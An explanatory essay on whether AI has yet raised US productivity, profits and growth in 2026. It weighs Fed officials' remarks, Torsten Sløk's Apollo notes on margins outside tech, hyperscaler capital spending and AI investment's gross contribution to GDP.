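TFP is too strict a test of whether AI has raised output per hour, because it leaves out gains from buying equipment such as AI servers. It also depends on figures that statisticians keep revising. Newsroom America reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics put second-quarter growth in output per hour at 1.4% in both August and September 2026. The bureau seems to have raised that to 2.1% by November, since 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) gives 2.1% for the previous quarter. Because these are annual rates, a revision of that size to one quarter changes growth over the year by less than 0.2 percentage points. A few such revisions could turn a 0.4% fall in TFP into no change, but not into rapid growth.

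Uncounted investment could hide more TFP growth. Imas cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that TFP would be 15.9% higher if the statistics counted the intangible investment that goes with computers and software. That gap in the level of TFP built up over many years, so it doesn't explain why growth is weak now. Uncounted work would have to rise by roughly $300 billion, or about 1% of GDP, to hide one percentage point of TFP growth in a single year, and by a further $300 billion to hide another point the next year. The official figures can't show whether this is happening because, as Highfill and Samuels point out, the national accounts have no separate line for AI.

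Better statistics helped settle the argument about computers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis didn't count software as investment until 1999, and economists took about 13 years after Solow's remark to agree that information technology had contributed a great deal to growth.

### Fed officials in November

Federal Reserve officials can't wait that long, because they have to set interest rates now and a more productive economy can grow faster without inflation. In a speech at Stanford on November 12, Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, showed a chart of productivity growth over more than a century, in which electricity and the internet had produced long booms (Daly 2026, *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*). She said enthusiasts had expected AI to match or exceed electricity, but "right now it doesn't look quite there". Her chart used ten-year averages, so three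 years of growth one percentage point above normal would raise the line by only 0.3 points. She did think technology was already driving a boom in GDP.

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said the next day that AI could raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", and that the size and timing of the gains were uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). On November 19 he said that data center construction was already pushing up demand and inflation, while productivity gains that might hold prices down would come only "in the future", as Schneider (2026) reported in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*.

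Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, has been more hopeful. In earlier speeches he argued that AI could make the economy more efficient and let it grow without more inflation, which might allow the Fed to cut interest rates. On November 16 he told a Fed conference on AI and productivity that AI might help generate ideas faster and keep growth "substantially higher than the long-run average". But he spent more time than before on the risks, Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. One was that the huge investments in AI might earn less than investors expect, which could lower share prices and raise unemployment.

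## July to November 2026: AI spending, company profits and economic growth

By the summer of 2026, Sløk was looking for AI's effects in company accounts as well as in national statistics. In *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector* (2026), a note dated June 30, he wrote that the value of AI companies "rests entirely on the promise" that profit margins in the S&P 493 will eventually climb, which they had not yet done. Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*, gives the figures behind Sløk's chart. Between early 2023 and early 2026, margins at the Magnificent Seven, the big technology companies that the S&P 493 leaves out, rose from around 15% to 25%, while margins at the other companies stayed near 10%.

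### Why returns could take years

Sløk thinks software and technology firms can build AI into their products almost overnight. Most other companies first have to redesign how they work and settle how AI may use their data, which takes longest in heavily regulated industries. His list of slow sectors covers most of the economy, including health care, banking, energy, manufacturing, construction, education and government.

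Rogelberg describes how Ricoh, a digital services company, gained slowly and at great expense from using AI to process insurance claims. It paid about $500,000 to consultants and $200,000 a month in AI fees, which made the work three times as expensive as doing it by hand. It cut the staff only from 44 to 39. The division's productivity eventually tripled, but that "took a hell of a long time to do," according to Peter Cappelli, the Wharton professor who led the case study.

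Sløk warned of a "painful repricing" of shares if AI productivity gains take five years to arrive instead of five months. Shares lose value when profits come later, because investors could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. Suppose investors require 9% a year and expect AI to add a fixed amount to a company's annual profit from then on. If the extra profit starts after five years instead of five months, it is worth about a third less today. If that expectation accounted for half of a share's price, the price would fall by about 16%. Companies that own AI chips would be hurt more, since much of the equipment they bought in 2026 could be obsolete by 2031.

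But Sløk's chart of expected and actual earnings through 2029 is an illustrative scenario, according to The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond"*, so the five years and the five months are not estimates. Investors also may not have been counting on quick gains outside technology. In February, Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech* reported that analysts had greatly raised their earnings forecasts for the Magnificent Seven since the tariff announcements of April 2025, but had hardly changed them for the S&P 493. Those forecasts imply that companies that buy AI will keep spending more on it without earning more themselves.

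### Whether margins are a good test

That can happen if competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers. In a simplified example where wages are the only cost and AI is free, a firm employs 100 people, who make 100 machines a year. AI then lets 90 people make the same number, but rival firms have the same tools, so the price falls.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, at $90,000 each | 100 | 90 |
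| Machines made | 100 | 100 |
| Price of a machine | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Profit margin | 10% | 10% |
| Revenue per worker | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Machines per worker** | **1.00** | **1.11** |

Productivity has risen by 11%, but neither the margin nor revenue per worker has moved. National statisticians would detect the gain if they adjusted for the lower price of machines. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that this is harder in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

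The example also casts doubt on Sløk's claim that AI companies depend entirely on higher margins among their customers. A firm that didn't use AI would still have costs of $90,000 a machine and would now make no profit, so it would pay for AI to stay in business. His other argument in the June note is stronger. Developers charge for AI by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. He wrote that if token prices fall toward zero, there won't be enough revenue for all the hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centers), even if demand surges.

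Margins also change for many reasons unrelated to AI. In *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (August 9, 2026), Sløk examined margins sector by sector. Health care margins had halved since 2015, energy and materials companies had lost most of their gains from 2022 and 2023, and the few real improvements looked like an ordinary recovery. He concluded that AI spending was raising only the margins of companies selling AI. But if a company pays a quarter of its revenue in wages and AI cuts that bill by 2%, its margin rises by only half a percentage point before it pays for the AI. That gain would be undetectable in a sector where margins have halved for other reasons.

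### The October note

On October 24, Sløk made the argument most bluntly in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, writing that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that Sløk's evidence was that margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the Magnificent Seven and flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Sløk also cited the San Francisco Fed's weak figures for adjusted total factor productivity.

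Kedrosky (2026) reports in *Nine Charts on the AI Boom* that revenue per worker at the S&P 493, adjusted for inflation, has been roughly flat since 2019. But by Furman's figures, national output per hour rose about 14% in the six years to the end of 2025. Either most of that growth happened outside these companies or their revenue per worker is a poor guide to productivity. The second is quite possible, because their revenue includes the cost of what they buy from suppliers and many of their workers are abroad. The rise in revenue per worker at the technology companies is also hard to interpret, because Kedrosky attributes it to layoffs as well as AI.

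The charts show no visible gain on average, which is consistent with small gains, gains that went to customers, or gains at some firms offset by losses at others. They therefore don't support a claim of "zero" gains.

Sløk wrote that mainstream companies had begun to treat tokens as a cost to control, while venture-backed companies were spending more and more on them. He thinks large companies do not need the newest models and will not pay for them. If so, they will probably buy AI more cheaply and use the most capable systems less. He expects AI to have little effect on the national economy as long as only a small part of it uses AI heavily.

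Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, expected AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy. Sløk was much less sure that companies could turn cheap intelligence into higher revenue and margins. "AI may be a great calculator, but in business, intelligence is mostly judgment," he wrote.

### Who is paying for the boom

On August 7, Apollo (2026) published Sløk's comparison of operating margins along the AI supply chain. Margins averaged 41% for makers of chips and equipment and −59% for developers of models and applications. This reverses the usual pattern, in which companies that deal directly with the final customer earn higher margins. Sløk concluded that investors, not customers, were funding the boom's profits. Chipmakers' profits are real, but they come from capital that the loss-making developers have raised, and they will stop if the developers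 can't raise more.

The −59% margin is an average of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses outside estimates from different quarters and weights both companies equally, so one could be close to breaking even while the other loses more than its entire revenue. Taken at face value, the figure means the developers spend $1.59 for every dollar of sales, so customers cover about 63% of their costs and investors subsidize the other 37%.

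Hyperscalers also buy many of the chips, and they can pay for them partly with profits from older businesses such as advertising and online retail. But *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that investment by the five largest hyperscalers was outpacing their earnings and leading them to borrow. They issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, four times their yearly average over the previous five years.

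Oracle is the most exposed of the five. It has nearly $130 billion of debt and spent $23.7 billion more cash than it took in in fiscal 2026, largely to build computing capacity for a $300 billion contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI can't pay, Oracle will struggle to find another customer of that size. Sløk's warning therefore holds even if he overstates the investors' share. The boom depends on continued financing, some of which comes from Apollo.

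### What executives report

Executives can see gains from AI that don't show up in profits, but most report none. A February study from the National Bureau of Economic Research drew on surveys of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% of firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the past three years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*). About two-thirds of the executives used AI, but only for around an hour and a half a week.

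The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. An effect of that size would take about 18 years to stand out in national data, by the rough method used earlier for the academic forecasts.

The American executives in the Atlanta Fed survey were more positive, though the gains they reported exceeded the measured ones. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that the gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Such gains should appear in sales before margins. Most firms also rent their AI from outside providers, so the fees reduce profits immediately, even if the benefits take years. A flat margin could mean that AI isn't benefiting a firm, or that the benefits are just enough to cover the cost.

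Companies' statements to investors fit this picture. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to sort about 911,000 sentences on productivity from the earnings calls of 5,198 American companies between 2000 and 2025. By the end of 2025, about 15% of these sentences mentioned AI. Roughly 95% of the sentences about AI referred to future gains, compared with about 75% of the others, and the pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025.

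This is good evidence for Sløk's view, because executives have a strong incentive to tell shareholders about gains they have already made. But the transcripts stop at the end of 2025, so they can't show whether executives began to report results in 2026, when AI agents became much more capable.

### The scale of the spending

Spending forecasts rose sharply, but the returns were still not visible. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, an October chart book (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026), gives forecasts of capital expenditure, or capex, for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Between September 2025 and September 2026, analysts raised their forecast of the five companies' combined spending in 2027 from $495 billion to $1,131 billion, and their forecast for 2026 from $465 billion to $892 billion.

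The chart book also compares AI with earlier building booms. Hyperscaler capex averages 1.9% of American GDP over 2022 to 2029, compared with 2.3% for railroads from 1865 to 1890 and 1.1% for telecommunications from 1996 to 2003. The AI figure depends on forecasts for its last few years, includes spending unrelated to AI, and leaves out some data centers that hyperscalers lease instead of building. Soto and colleagues note that last problem with capex figures in general. Railroads lasted much longer than AI chips do, so AI investment has to pay for itself faster.

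By a rough calculation, the $1,131 billion planned for 2027 must earn about $260 billion a year after running costs, if the equipment lasts six years and investors want a 10% annual return. That is around 0.8% of American GDP for one year's spending, while Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by a total of only 0.7% over ten years. The comparison is loose, because the five companies have customers around the world and use data centers for much besides AI. Still, spending at this rate seems unlikely to pay off if Acemoglu is right.

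### How AI spending adds to growth

On November 19, Sløk wrote that AI investment had contributed about 1.3 percentage points of the economy's growth of about 2% over the previous three quarters, or 65% of the total. Software and computers contributed the most. He called AI the number one source of American growth.

This can be true even if AI has not made a single customer more productive. GDP counts what a country produces:

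**GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports**

When a company builds a data center, the construction adds to GDP immediately as investment, and the amount doesn't depend on how many paying customers the center later attracts. Any benefits to users come later and appear elsewhere in the national accounts.

Sløk's figure is gross, meaning it does not subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $60 million on servers made in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so American GDP rises by only $40 million. If half of the spending behind Sløk's 1.3 points went on imports, the net contribution would be 0.65 points, or about a third of growth.

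The true import share is uncertain, though it is probably lower for software than for computers. Sløk expected the net boost to be "somewhat smaller", but Soto and colleagues found that in quarters when imports rose sharply, they offset much of the gross investment. The trade figures also suggest that AI-related imports are large. The monthly trade deficit was back above $100 billion by October, which Cloud Y (2026) links to these imports in *The AI investment boom Trumps tariffs policy*. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *When the Chips Are Down* that a loss of faith in AI need not cause an American recession, because so much of the money has gone to imported equipment.

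Subtracting the 1.3 points to get 0.7% growth without AI assumes the rest of the economy would have stayed the same. Slow Boring, a politics and economics newsletter, calls this kind of reasoning a mistake. Without data centers, some of the same workers and savings would have gone into other projects. Hatzius partly blames AI-linked borrowing for the rise of about one percentage point in long-term interest rates since early 2026, and higher rates discourage other investment. But he also estimates that gains in AI shares added 0.4 points to growth in consumer spending over the past year, an effect Sløk's figure leaves out.

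Investment also adds to growth only while it is increasing. If the five companies spent $1,131 billion in both 2027 and 2028, their spending would add nothing to growth in 2028. Analysts expect a slower rise in 2027, of about 27%. Lichtenberg reports that Hatzius thinks the boost from AI will peak in late 2026 or early 2027. After that, AI can keep raising growth only if it makes the companies and people who use it more productive, or if spending accelerates again.

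### Sløk's position in late 2026

Sløk has been more consistent about productivity than about the wider outlook. His June mid-year outlook covered the AI boom as one of the main forces shaping the economy. By October he was calling the fall in AI assets "The AI Reset", and Apollo's *Could an AI Reset Expose a Stagflationary Economy?* raised the possibility that the fall would reveal weak growth combined with high inflation. On November 14 he described strong growth and a continuing AI spending boom, and thought the Federal Reserve might have to raise interest rates much more than markets expected. Around the start of December, Apollo's *The FOMC Is Repeating the ECB's 2011 Mistake* warned the Fed against raising rates while the economy was slowing.

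In his November 14 note, Sløk put the economy's potential growth at 2% and treated any faster growth as a cause of inflation. That fits his finding on productivity, because an economist who thought AI was already making the country much more productive would have used a higher number.

His view of jobs is harder to reconcile with it. On November 15, Sløk wrote that AI was making it easier to start a business and that its job-creating effect was "far bigger than the labor displacement effect". He cited rising entrepreneurship in every age group and a chart showing that firms using AI expected to hire faster than firms not using it. Those are only expectations, and growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI. By contrast, Hatzius found in Goldman's data that wider use of AI went with slower employment growth and higher unemployment across industries outside manufacturing, though this too is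 only a correlation.

Eight days later, Kotlikoff wrote in a summary of his interview with Sløk that Sløk saw no sign of AI in national employment. Both statements can be true if AI has so far created and destroyed very few jobs. In that case, "far bigger" describes a difference between two small numbers, and workers can learn little from it about what will happen when companies use AI more heavily.

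Sløk's optimism about jobs also rests on the Jevons paradox, the idea that people may use more of something in total when it becomes cheaper to use. If AI halves the cost of legal advice, for example, clients may want so much more of it that law firms hire. This argument fits his evidence on margins, because it requires firms to pass their savings on to customers. It is hard to reconcile with his finding no productivity gain, because the advice becomes cheaper only if lawyers can produce more of it per hour. New businesses could explain part of the discrepancy, because they are not in the S&P 493 and are still too small to move the national figures.

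In the interview, Sløk acknowledged that AI would have to deliver major productivity gains to justify even the money companies have already spent. Kotlikoff says AI is on track to account for more than half of American net investment by 2028 and two-thirds by 2030. The two economists discussed whether AI could raise productivity dramatically without producing enough profit to pay for the investment. Kotlikoff thinks that would be bad for shareholders and great for the country, unless a stock market plunge caused a recession.
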